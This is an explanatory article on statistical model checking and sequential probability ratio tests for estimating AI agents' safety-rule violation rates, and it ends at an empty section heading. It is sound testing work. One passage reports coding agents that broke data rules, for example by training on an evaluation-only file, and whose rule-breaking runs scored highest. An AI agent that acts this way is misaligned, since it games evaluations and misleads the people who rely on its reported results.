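# Statistical model checking and sequential tests for the safety of AI agents

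## Checking an agent's safety by sampling its runs

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system breaks a rule. The tester runs the system many times, checks each run against the rule, and infers the rate of violations from the count, with a stated chance of being wrong. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s for systems too large to analyse exactly. Its use on AI agents is newer. An agent here is a language model inside a harness, the program that passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls in the model's output (such as reading a file or running a command) and decides when the work ends. An agent can behave differently from run to run, so testing a claim such as "it breaks this rule in fewer than 2% of runs" requires a sample, and every run takes time and money. In a sequential test, the tester checks the results after each run and stops as soon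 as they are sufficient to judge the claim.

### Runs, traces and verdicts

A run (or rollout) is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first input until the run ends or reaches the step limit. At each step, the model receives all the text so far and produces a response, and the harness carries out any tool call and adds the result to the text for the next step. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations in that run.

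Suppose a company uses a coding agent that fixes bugs in its software and can also deploy the new version (put it into service). The company's one rule is that the agent must never deploy before the tests have passed in that run. The trace "edit, test (fail), edit, test (pass), deploy" follows the rule. The trace "edit, test (fail), deploy" breaks it, and so does "edit, deploy, test (pass)", in which each step is harmless by itself but the order is wrong.

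A rule like this is a temporal safety property, meaning a rule about the order of events whose violation can be seen in a finite part of a trace. Once the agent has deployed too early, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. The verdict is the yes-or-no result of checking one trace against the property. Writing the rule as a temporal logic formula and scoring traces correctly are separate problems, and for now we assume that the verdicts are right.

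The violation rate v is the probability that a run breaks the property, given some way of drawing tasks and runs. The company considers a violation rate of 2% unacceptable and 0.5% acceptable. It tolerates a 5% chance of passing a bad agent and a 5% chance of failing a good one.

The same agent, on the same task, may deploy too early in one run and not in the next, mostly because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and the software then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but runs still differ because of rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel hardware and the way a server batches requests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times each, at two temperatures,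 on a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks. At temperature 0, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst repeat and 25.2% in its best.

Small differences then grow, because each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. Bjarnason and colleagues found one pair of runs at temperature 0 whose output was identical for 93 tokens and differed slightly in wording at the 94th. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

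A single clean run is weak evidence about an agent's violation rate v. An agent with an unacceptable rate of 2% produces a clean run 98% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 0.5% does so 99.5% of the time, so one clean run barely helps distinguish them. Even a hundred clean runs in a row would occur 13% of the time with the 2% agent.

Rates of this size do occur. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Ten of the 312 runs (3.2%) broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Those rules concern the use of data, not the order of events, but the same arithmetic applies. At that rate, a team that tried its agent three times would see no violation about nine times in ten. The ten runs also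 included the seven with the highest scores, so a team that kept the best of several attempts without checking for compliance would tend to pick one that broke the rules.

### Exploring every state

Model checking, the older way to check a system against a temporal rule, explores every reachable state instead of sampling runs. It dates from the early 1980s and has been used mostly in hardware design. The checker works on a model of the system, which is a finite set of states and the possible transitions between them. It either proves that the rule always holds or produces a path that breaks it. This is easy for a fixed deployment script. The state consists of the script's current line, whether the tests have passed, and whether the new version is live. The checker searches for any path on which the new version goes live before the tests have passed. If the transitions have probabilities,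 a probabilistic model checker computes the exact probability of such a path.

The number of states a model checker must examine multiplies with every added component. It grows especially fast with a language model because the next token depends on all the preceding text, so every different text is a different state. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² continuations of just five tokens. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, reduced this number by following only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to cover 80% of the probability but never more than 15 tokens. For Mistral-7B, five tokens of text still produced about 255,000 states and took some 13 hours to build and check. If each step keeps only 80% of the probability, the five-token tree covers about a third of the total (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which is too little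 to be useful to a company worried about a 2% violation rate.

Exact checking works when the agent's world is tiny. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool for checking language models that choose moves in small simulated worlds, mostly grids. The user supplies a safety property and a complete model of the world, including its probabilities. The tool writes the current state as a prompt, parses the language model's reply into an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats until it finds no new states. Storm, a standard model checker, then computes the exact probability of a violation.

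One of these worlds is Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, where the player slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the five small open models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional reinforcement-learning policy. The fifth had a probability of 0, but it could reach only four squares, none of which was the goal.

These figures contain no sampling error, which no amount of testing can match. But the largest case that the tool completed had 691 states, and one small reasoning model hit the five-hour time limit on a toy stock market. The method also requires that the same prompt always give the same reply, which the researchers ensured by fixing the random seeds, and that the language model receive only the current state, not the history. A coding agent in normal use meets neither condition, and nobody has a complete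 probabilistic model of a company's repository, tests and servers. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and estimated that existing verified systems can handle 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies demonstrated model checking on realistic long tasks, where a plan may run to hundreds of actions.

### Sampling instead of exploring

Statistical model checking dispenses with the map of states and needs only the ability to run the system:

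1. Draw a task and run the agent on it.
2. Check the trace against the property.
3. Record 1 if the run broke the property and 0 if it did not.
4. Repeat, keeping each run independent of the others (an assumption that real test suites can strain).
5. Decide from the record whether the agent passes or fails.

The stopping rule determines, from the verdicts so far, whether to run the agent again or go on to the decision.

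Statistical model checking has two origins. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) borrowed a technique that inspectors use to accept or reject a batch of goods after examining some of the items. Each simulated run of a system either satisfies a given property or doesn't, and a statistical test decides whether the probability of satisfying it is above or below a threshold. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) instead estimated the probability itself to within a chosen margin, using a number of runs that the user can compute beforehand.

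The main example was the textbook dining philosophers problem, in which philosophers around a table share forks and a protocol has to keep them all from getting stuck. With 25 philosophers, the model has about 10²⁴ states. The exact checker PRISM could still handle that many, but it ran out of memory at 30 philosophers. Its success at 25 shows that exact checking can work on a huge number of states when the system has a regular structure. The sampling tool handled 100 philosophers because it stores at most one run at a time.

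Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, list the drawbacks of sampling: the answer is never certain, high accuracy takes a very large sample, and every choice in the system must have a probability. The last requirement matters for agents because there is no single v to measure until the tester has settled on a mix of tasks, such as how often users ask for an urgent fix and how often for a routine update.

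Sampling was also fast in the settings where it was first developed. At the precision that Hérault and colleagues chose, their formula calls for roughly 950,000 runs, and for 25 dining philosophers an ordinary workstation of the time needed less than nine minutes. Runs that involve a language model take far longer. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model drove a single member. Twenty simulations took about two and a half hours (8,917 seconds), compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Twenty were enough only because the outcomes barely varied and the target was an interval ten percentage points wide, which is far too wide to tell 0.5% from 2%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing agents after each change to them, calculates that an ordinary test suite of 50 scenarios, with 100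 trials each, requires 5,000 full runs per check.

### Estimating a rate and testing it

The tester can use the record of zeros and ones for estimation or for testing. Estimation gives a value for v with an interval around it. Testing determines only which side of a threshold v lies on, and the result is a pass or a fail.

Suppose the coding agent breaks the rule in 4 of 400 runs. The estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.5%. This doesn't settle whether to use the agent, because the interval contains both the acceptable and the unacceptable rate. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, the manual for the checker mentioned above, says that the interval methods return no answer when the threshold falls inside the interval. A test always ends in one of its two answers. It can also need far fewer runs when the agent is plainly bad, because it doesn't have to determine whether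 the agent breaks the rule in 30% of runs or in 35%.

### Two errors and an indifference region

A false pass means accepting an agent whose violation rate is at or above the unacceptable rate, here 2%. A false fail means rejecting an agent whose violation rate is at or below the acceptable rate, here 0.5%. The probability of a false pass is α and that of a false fail is β, and the company wants both to be at most 5%. PRISM also uses α for the false pass, but Younes and Simmons use it for the false fail. Most authors count successes instead of violations, which turns the example into a threshold of 98.75% on the share of clean runs, with a margin of 0.75 percentage points on either side.

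These limits apply to the chance that a bad agent passes or a good one fails, which is easily confused with the chance that an agent that passed is bad. The latter also depends on how many of the submitted agents are bad. Suppose that of every 100 agents submitted, 90 are bad and break the rule in 2% of runs, while 10 are good and break it in 0.5%. If both error rates are 5%, four or five of the bad agents pass, along with nine or ten of the good ones, so about a third of the agents that pass are bad. Younes and Simmons state the guarantee both as the chance of a wrong answer given the truth and as the chance that the answer is wrong given what the test answered, but only the first follows from the test.

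The range between 0.5% and 2% is the indifference region, where the test doesn't guarantee which answer it gives. This can look like a loophole that a single cutoff would close, by passing every agent below 2% and failing every agent above it.

An agent's chance of passing changes smoothly with its violation rate v. Over a modest number of runs, agents at 1.99% and 2.01% produce almost the same records of zeros and ones, so a test cannot pass one with a probability above 95% and the other with a probability below 5%. After n runs, the observed rate scatters around v with a standard deviation of √(v(1−v)/n). For v = 2% and 10,000 runs, this is 0.14 percentage points, seven times the gap between the two agents. Holding both errors to 5% requires a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations, which takes some 5.3 million runs. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, a run cost $0.08 with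 one harness and $1.86 with another at list prices. At those prices, the company would pay between $420,000 and almost $10 million to resolve a difference of two violations in ten thousand runs.

Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 2% takes several hundred runs, by the same rough calculation. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap quadruples it, and the company has to decide which differences are worth the extra runs. An agent between the two rates, at 1% for example, may pass or fail, and the company has accepted either outcome in advance. The probability of passing changes smoothly with the failure rate. This rules out a sharp threshold, but it also offers some protection, since an agent at 1.9% passes only a little more often than one at 2%.

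There are several views on when to stop running the agent. The simplest is to fix the number of runs in advance and decide only at the end. Those who follow the statistician Abraham Wald stop as soon as the verdicts are sufficiently more likely under one of the two candidate rates than under the other. Advocates of anytime-valid methods want an error guarantee that holds whenever they stop, even if they hadn't planned to stop then. Others think fresh runs take too many resources to be the only evidence, and would decide only after adding other evidence, such as earlier tests or knowledge of the agent's structure.

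## Fixing the number of runs in advance

A tester who fixes the sample in advance chooses a number of runs n and a cut-off c, carries out all n runs, and passes the agent if at most c of them break the rule. Statisticians call the pair (n, c) a single sampling plan. For the company with the coding agent (2% unacceptable, 0.5% acceptable, both error rates at most 5%), the smallest plan that meets these limits is 523 runs with at most five violations.

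With a fixed number of runs, the company knows what the test will cost before it starts. At the $0.08 to $1.86 per run quoted earlier, 523 runs cost between $42 and $973. Hérault and colleagues counted this as an advantage of their own method over the sequential procedure of Younes and Simmons, which gives no sample size in advance. The runs can also be done in parallel, because whether to do the next run never depends on the result of the last. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha preferred a fixed sample to a sequential test for this reason in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*. If a run takes ten minutes, 523 runs take 87 hours one after another and about an hour on a hundred machines. Legay and Delahaye report that Younes later showed sequential tests to be easy to parallelise too, so this advantage is smaller than it looks.

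The company can also register the plan with an auditor before the first run, specifying the version of the agent, the mix of tasks, the number of runs (523) and the maximum number of violations allowed (five). Nobody can then stop early because the results happen to look good, and anyone who doubts the result can check it by counting the runs and violations. The number of violations in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution, so both error rates are finite sums that a spreadsheet can compute exactly.

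### From clean runs to a sampling plan

If an agent's violation rate is v, the probability that it passes the plan (n, c) is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) vⁱ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs contain the violations. This probability must be at most 5% when v is 2% and at least 95% when v is 0.5%.

The plans that need the fewest runs allow no violations. The sum then has a single term, (1 − v)ⁿ. To rule out a violation rate of 2% or more at 95% confidence, the tester needs 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, or 149 runs without a violation.

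This test often rejects good agents. An agent that breaks the rule in 0.5% of runs has only a 47% chance of completing 149 runs without a violation (0.995¹⁴⁹), so more than half the time the company would reject an agent it is happy to deploy. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would have to break the rule no more than about once in 2,900 runs.

Allowing a few violations, and adding enough runs to keep bad agents out, gives good agents a better chance:

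| Violations allowed | Fewest runs that keep false passes to 5% | Chance that an agent at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% |
| 4 | 456 | 92% |
| 5 | 523 | 95% |

Only the last row meets both limits, and it does so narrowly, with a 4.99% chance of a false pass at 2% and a 4.97% chance of a false fail at 0.5%. A plan that allows five violations works only with 523 runs, because with 522 a bad agent passes slightly too often and with 524 a good one fails slightly too often. An agent at 1%, inside the indifference region, passes about 58% of the time.

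Five violations in 523 runs is a rate of 0.96%, below the 1.25% midpoint between the two rates. The count varies more for an agent at 2% than for one at 0.5%, so the best cut-off is closer to the lower rate. Sen and colleagues instead put the cut-off at the threshold and look for the smallest n that meets both limits. With a threshold of 1.25%, their rule needs 719 runs for the coding agent.

Each row of the table keeps false passes to 5% only if the tester picks that row before testing. Suppose the tester starts with 149 runs and, whenever the agent fails, moves down a row and adds the extra runs to those already done. An agent with a 2% violation rate then has six chances to pass, and it passes about 13% of the time. Registering the plan matters because each decision to continue looks reasonable, since one violation in 149 runs is only weak evidence against the agent.

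### An exact interval for the rate

The company may want to report a rate along with the pass or fail. The same binomial sums give one, through the Clopper-Pearson interval. Let k be the number of violations in n runs, and let δ be the chance the tester accepts that the interval misses the true rate. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of only δ/2. The lower end is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. Software usually finds both ends as quantiles of the beta distribution:

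lower end = B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1), upper end = B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta variable with parameters a and b falls with probability q. When k is 0 the lower end is 0. The interval quoted earlier for 4 violations in 400 runs comes from these formulas.

Coverage, meaning how often such intervals contain the true rate, is at least 1 − δ for every rate and every fixed n. The textbook interval, v̂ ± 1.96√(v̂(1 − v̂)/n) with v̂ for the observed rate, has no such guarantee. After 149 runs without a violation, it is 0% ± 0%, which would mean that the agent certainly never breaks the rule. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend Clopper-Pearson. They found that three of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs default to a method without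 guaranteed coverage.

The sampling plan passes an agent exactly when the upper end of the agent's one-sided 95% interval is at or below the unacceptable rate of 2%. A two-sided 95% interval can include that rate even when the agent passes, because it splits its 5% between errors in both directions, while the plan allows the full 5% for a false pass. For example, an agent with five violations in 523 runs passes. Its two-sided interval goes from 0.31% to 2.2%, and its one-sided interval ends just below 2%.

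### The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound

Many statistical model checkers take their sample size from a simpler formula, based on the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. For yes-or-no outcomes it is also called the Okamoto bound, after the statistician who proved it in 1959. It limits the chance that the observed rate v̂ exceeds the true rate v by a margin ε or more:

P(v̂ − v ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The proof is short. Let X be a single verdict (0 or 1) and s any positive number. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of s times the total error, gives

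P(v̂ − v ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · (E[e^(s(X − v))])ⁿ.

Hoeffding showed that the expectation on the right is at most e^(s²/8) for any X between 0 and 1. The exponent of the whole bound is then −snε + ns²/8. It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals −2nε².

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the chance of missing by ε or more either way is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

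n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of one percentage point with δ = 5% requires 18,445 runs. Lowering δ adds few runs because the number of runs depends on δ only through a logarithm. Hérault and colleagues used a looser version, 4 ln(2/δ)/ε², which requires eight times as many runs. Their settings required roughly 950,000 runs, but about 119,000 would have given the same guarantee.

The formula doesn't include the rate v, so the tester can use it without knowing v. But it requires more runs than necessary when violations are rare, because it assumes the largest possible variance. The 1/8 in Hoeffding's step is half of 1/4, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. A verdict's variance is v(1 − v), which reaches 1/4 only when v is one half. At v = 2% it is about a thirteenth of that maximum, and at 0.5% about a fiftieth.

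To turn the bound into a test for the coding agent, put the cut-off midway between the two rates, at 1.25%. The observed rate then has to be off by 0.75 percentage points in one particular direction to cause an error, so the one-sided bound is enough, and

n = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.0075²) ≈ 26,629.

That is 51 times the 523 runs of the exact plan, and it would cost between about $2,100 and $49,500. With so many runs, the true chance of passing an agent at 2% is below one in 10¹⁸, which is far more certainty than the company asked for. A sharper form of Chernoff's bound, which keeps the two rates in the exponent, reduces the number to about 1,170 runs. So most of the excess comes from assuming the largest variance, and the rest comes from using a bound where the binomial sum is available.

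Budde and colleagues advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities, although three of the five tools with a sound default for fixed samples use it. For the same margin of one percentage point, Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, while the Okamoto bound needs 18,445. Clopper-Pearson needs the most runs when the observed rate is one half. A tester who expects a low rate can reduce this number by first using part of δ on a small sample that gives a rough range for v. The main sample then only has to be large enough for the rate in that range that requires the most runs.

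### Estimation as a sampling plan in disguise

A tester who wants only a pass or a fail can estimate the rate and pass the agent if the estimate is at or below the threshold. In *Error Control for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2006), Younes proved that this method needs at least as many runs as the best single sampling plan with the same error limits and indifference region.

The estimate is the number of violations divided by n, so it is at or below a threshold θ exactly when there are at most nθ violations. Since the number of violations is whole, this is the same as allowing at most c violations, where c is nθ rounded down. The estimation procedure is therefore a single sampling plan whose n comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula. The best such plan has by definition the smallest n that meets the limits, so its n can't be larger than the formula's.

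Younes also calculated that, with both error limits at 1% and a margin of one percentage point on either side of the threshold, estimation takes 26,492 runs wherever the threshold is. The best sampling plan takes 13,527 runs at a threshold of 0.5 and 4,861 at 0.9. At 0.5 the variance is close to its maximum, so the factor of two comes from the slack in the exponential bound and from guarding against errors in both directions at once. The gap widens as the threshold moves away from 0.5, and safety rules for agents have thresholds near 0 or 1.

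A company still needs an estimated rate and an interval if it hasn't settled on a threshold or wants to compare this month's agent with last month's. It can calculate both from the runs of a sampling plan afterwards, using the Clopper-Pearson method for the interval.

### Traces that already exist

Sometimes the tester can't choose the number of runs. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, considered deployed systems that an outsider can watch but not run on demand. They argued that a large network built from many vendors' parts is often impossible to model and may have to be in service before anyone can measure it properly. The company with the coding agent would be in a similar position if it had logs of 300 runs from last month and had since replaced the underlying model.

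As Legay and Delahaye point out, the number of runs is given here, so the tester can't choose it to meet error limits. The tester can only report how strongly the logs support one answer. Sen and colleagues measured this with the p-value, the probability of a record at least as extreme as the one observed if the opposite answer were true. Suppose 2 of the 300 logged runs broke the rule. An agent that breaks the rule in 2% of runs would produce two or fewer violations 6% of the time, so the p-value for "below 2%" is 0.06. The company has to decide whether that is good enough, and it can't collect more evidence about the old agent.

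Younes, in *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*, accepted the setting but objected to parts of the method, including the cut-off. Suppose a property must hold with a probability of at least 1%, and 5 of 501 traces satisfy it. The observed share is just under 1%, so the rule of Sen and colleagues gives the answer no, with a p-value of 0.614. Younes would always choose the answer with the lower p-value, which here is yes, at 0.562. The difference matters little because neither p-value is strong evidence, and Younes concedes that the original cut-off doesn't make the algorithm unsound. He did correct an error in the treatment of nested properties, which have one probability requirement inside another. Legay and Delahaye later wrote that Younes had shown the earlier solution to be incorrect, but that is too strong for a simple rule like the coding agent's.

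Younes's point about incomplete traces matters more for agents. Sen and colleagues had assumed that every trace is long enough to show whether the requirement is met. In Younes's example, a system must reach a certain state within 100 time units with a probability of at least 90%, but its true probability is 63%. All the traces stop before time 50. On average, 39 of 100 have reached the state by then and the other 61 are undecided. An analyst who drops the undecided traces is left with 39 successes out of 39, and concludes with a p-value of 0.016 that the system meets the requirement. If the analyst keeps them and allows for every way they could have ended, the p-value can be almost anything between 0 and 1, so the traces don't settle whether the system meets the requirement.

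Agent logs can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 40 of the company's 300 logs break off before the agent has either deployed or finished. These logs may come mostly from long runs in which the tests kept failing, and the agent could well be most likely to deploy too early in those runs. The company can count all 40 as following the rule, then count all 40 as breaking it, and report that between 2 and 42 of the 300 runs broke the rule, or 0.7% to 14%. That range is too wide to support a decision, but dropping the 40 logs would hide the uncertainty.

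The two sides also disagreed about speed. Sen and colleagues reported that their tool was faster than an earlier sequential one in at least some cases, at p-values around 10⁻⁸. They also acknowledged that their tool couldn't guarantee a bound on the error. Younes objected that the algorithm hadn't chosen the sample sizes in those experiments; Sen had told him that the team picked them by hand after earlier trials. A sequential test has to work out how many samples it needs as it runs, so its running time isn't comparable to that of a procedure that starts with a suitable sample size. The objection seems right, and it also applies to anyone who tries several sample sizes on an agent and reports the one that gave a clear answer, because that sample size wasn't fixed in advance.

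Younes regarded the two approaches as complementary. Existing traces are worth analysing when nothing else is available, but a tester who can run the system should do so, because that is the only way to set the error rates in advance.

### Paying for runs after the answer is clear

The main drawback of a fixed plan is that the tester pays for every run, even after the result is clear. Suppose the coding agent deploys too early in each of its first six runs. It has already failed, since the plan allows only five violations, but the plan still requires another 517 runs, which would cost the company about $960 at $1.86 each.

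One fix is to stop as soon as the remaining runs can't change the result. For example, an agent that breaks the rule in 30% of its runs reaches its sixth violation after 20 runs on average. Stopping early doesn't change either error rate, because every agent gets the same result as it would have after 523 runs. But the share of violations at the stopping point tends to overstate v, so the company shouldn't report it as an estimate.

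Stopping as soon as the result is certain saves at most five of the 523 runs on an agent that passes. Even if the agent never breaks the rule, a pass is certain only after 518 runs, when five runs remain and violations in all five would still be a pass.

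## Wald's sequential probability ratio test

For most agents, the 523-run plan continues long after the answer is fairly clear. Suppose the coding agent completes its first 194 runs without breaking the rule. An agent that breaks the rule in 0.5% of runs would do this 38% of the time, and one that breaks it in 2% of runs would do so only 2% of the time, so this record is 19 times as likely at the lower rate. The fixed plan would still need at least 324 more runs to pass the agent, even if the tester stopped as soon as the result was certain.

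In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) fixed the strength of the evidence instead of the number of runs. After every run of his sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the tester calculates the ratio of the likelihoods of the results so far under two candidate rates, and stops once that ratio is high enough or low enough. The reference article *Sequential Analysis* traces the idea to the double sampling that Dodge and Romig worked on in 1929, in which a factory inspector takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. With the SPRT, the tester decides whether to continue after every item. Younes and Simmons chose the SPRT for statistical model checking because it needs few samples on average, and researchers have since tried it on language-model agents.

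### Updating the ratio after each run

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the record if the agent's violation rate is 2%, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.5%. For a record of n runs with k violations,

Λ = (0.02 / 0.005)ᵏ × (0.98 / 0.995)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each violation multiplies the ratio by 4, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.985. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. A violation adds 1.386 to the log ratio and a clean run subtracts 0.0152, so one violation cancels out about 91 clean runs. With both error rates at 5%, the test fails the agent when the log ratio rises to +2.944 and passes it when the log ratio falls to −2.944.

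Here is a short series with three violations:

| Runs | Verdict | Log ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | −0.015 |
| 2 | clean | −0.030 |
| 3 | violation | 1.356 |
| 4 to 40 | clean | 0.794 |
| 41 | violation | 2.180 |
| 42 to 69 | clean | 1.755 |
| 70 | violation | 3.141 |

The agent fails the test at run 70. If every run after run 3 had been safe, the log ratio would have fallen to the lower limit at run 287 and the agent would have passed.

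The tester doesn't need to compute logarithms during the test, because the two limits translate into run numbers:

| Violations so far | Pass at run | Fail if the latest violation came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 287 | – |
| 2 | 379 | – |
| 3 | 471 | 82 |
| 4 | 563 | 175 |
| 5 | 656 | 267 |
| 6 | 748 | 359 |

The table continues with about 92 more runs for each extra violation. No agent can fail with fewer than three violations. An agent that breaks the rule in 30% of its runs fails after about 10 runs on average, half as many as under the fixed plan with early stopping.

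Two papers on statistical model checking print the test's decisions the wrong way round, so code based on them needs checking. Younes and Simmons, and later Legay and Delahaye, put the likelihood under the lower success rate in the numerator, which makes a large ratio evidence against the system. Yet both papers accept the system when the ratio reaches the upper limit. A program that followed them literally would accept agents with low success rates and reject those with high ones.

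### Where the limits come from

Call the upper limit A and the lower limit B, and consider every record on which the test passes an agent. Each of these records is at most B times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, because that is the condition for passing. Adding up their probabilities at 2% gives α, the chance of a false pass. Adding them up at 0.5% gives 1 − β, the chance that a good agent passes. So α is at most B times 1 − β. The records that end in a fail are each at least A times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, and the same addition gives a second inequality:

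α ≤ B(1 − β) and 1 − α ≥ Aβ.

If the ratio always landed exactly on a limit when the test stopped, both inequalities would be equalities, and the tester could solve them for the limits:

B = α / (1 − β) and A = (1 − α) / β.

These are Wald's limits. When both error probabilities are 5%, the limits are 1/19 and 19, with natural logarithms of ±2.944. The derivation doesn't require the distribution of the number of runs, which is hard to calculate. The inequalities hold even when the observations aren't independent, although the likelihood ratio is then harder to compute (*Sequential probability ratio test*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

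To keep false passes to 5%, the SPRT needs 194 clean runs, while the fixed plan that allows no violations needs only 149. The SPRT needs more because an agent that breaks the rule once can still pass later, whereas under the fixed plan it has failed. The 5% therefore has to cover all the ways to pass. An agent that breaks the rule in 2% of runs passes with no violations about 2.0% of the time, with one violation 1.2% of the time, with two 0.7% of the time, and so on with smaller and smaller probabilities.

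If the company set the acceptable violation rate to zero, a good agent could never produce a violation, so the first violation would be enough to reject the agent. β would then be zero and the lower limit would be 0.05, which a series without violations reaches after 149 runs. The SPRT would become the fixed plan that allows no violations, stopped at the first violation. Legay and Delahaye mention that the SPRT also reduces to a fixed plan for thresholds of 0 and 1, where a fixed plan is already optimal.

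### The optimality theorem

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer runs on average than the SPRT at either of the two rates the SPRT compares. For example, if an SPRT compares rates of 2% and 0.5%, any other test whose false-pass rate at 2% and false-fail rate at 0.5% are no higher than the SPRT's needs at least as many runs on average, both when the agent's rate is 2% and when it is 0.5%.

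The theorem covers two simple hypotheses, each of which specifies a single rate. Because worse agents pass less often, the limit on false passes at 2% also holds for every agent above 2%, and the limit on false fails at 0.5% also holds for every agent below 0.5%. The optimality result does not extend to the average number of runs for an agent at 1%, or to the length of the longest tests.

To find the average at the two named rates, Wald used an identity: the expected log ratio at the end of the test equals the expected number of runs times the average change per run. At 0.5% the average change is

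0.005 × 1.386 − 0.995 × 0.0152 = −0.00818.

The test ends at −2.944 about 95% of the time and at +2.944 about 5% of the time, so its final value averages −2.650. Dividing that average by the average change per run gives an expected length of 324 runs. At 2%, the average change is +0.01284 and the expected length is 206 runs.

The identity can't be used to find the expected number of runs at a violation rate of about 1.08%, because the changes from violations and clean runs average to zero. In *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*, Wald acknowledged that his first limits on the expected number were of little practical value near this rate, and derived closer ones. The expected square of the final log ratio (2.944² = 8.67) equals the expected number of runs times the average squared change (0.0211), which gives a rough estimate of 412 runs.

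All three figures are somewhat too low, because they assume that the log ratio stops exactly on a limit. For yes-or-no verdicts it's possible to calculate the averages directly, by following the probability of each number of violations from run to run:

| Violation rate | Wald's formula | Direct calculation | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 324 | 336 | 523 |
| 1.08% | 412 | 480 | 523 |
| 2% | 206 | 244 | 523 |

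On the direct figures, the company saves 36% of its runs on a good agent and 53% on a bad one. At $1.86 per run, the average test of a good agent costs about $625 instead of $973. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics puts the saving at half or more in many cases, but here only the test of the bad agent saves that much.

### Slow answers between the two rates

Inside the indifference region, the SPRT guarantees no more about its answer than the fixed plan does, and it also needs the most runs there. An agent at 1.08% passes about 54% of the time, so the company uses 480 runs on average to get an answer that is close to random. Younes and Simmons saw the same rise in the number of runs near the threshold in their simulations.

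Some tests run much longer than the average. The SPRT ends with probability 1, but the number of runs it can take has no upper limit. For an agent at 1.08%, a third of tests take more than 523 runs, and about one in a hundred takes more than 1,850, which would cost around $3,400 at the higher price. Tests also take longer than the fixed plan 14% of the time for a good agent at 0.5% and 9% of the time for a bad agent at 2%.

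Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, computed this comparison exactly for several other pairs of rates. To tell 5% from 15% with both errors at 5%, a fixed plan takes 93 observations. At the least favourable rate in between, the SPRT averages 72, but one test in a hundred takes at least 269. With both errors at 0.1%, the fixed plan takes 322 observations and the SPRT averages 388. The SPRT's average starts to exceed the fixed plan's size when the errors are between 1% and 0.5%. A company that wants very small error rates, as it might for a serious safety rule, is therefore more exposed to long tests if its agent's true rate lies between the two being tested.

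In the 1950s Kiefer and Weiss posed the problem of finding the test with the lowest average number of observations at its worst rate, the true rate at which it takes longest on average. Novikov and colleagues computed such tests numerically. For testing a rate of 5% against 15% with 5% error probabilities, their test averages 65 observations at its worst rate and never takes more than 182. When the true rate is 5% or 15%, it needs on average about half as many observations as a fixed plan. The SPRT needs no more observations on average than this test at those two rates, by the theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz. By choosing this test over the SPRT, the company would accept slightly longer tests on average for clearly good and clearly bad agents in order to avoid very long tests.

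Lorden's simpler way to put an upper limit on the number of runs is to run two one-sided tests together. The tester picks a rate in the middle, say 1.08%, and keeps two ratios, one comparing the middle rate with 0.5% and the other comparing it with 2%. The agent fails if the first ratio reaches 20 and passes if the second one does. Both errors are then at most 5%, and one of the ratios always reaches 20 within about 1,170 runs. But a series with no failures now takes 322 runs to pass instead of 194. Lorden's test comes close to the Kiefer-Weiss optimum as the error limits shrink towards zero, but this doesn't guarantee that it is close at 5%.

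### Stopping at a budget

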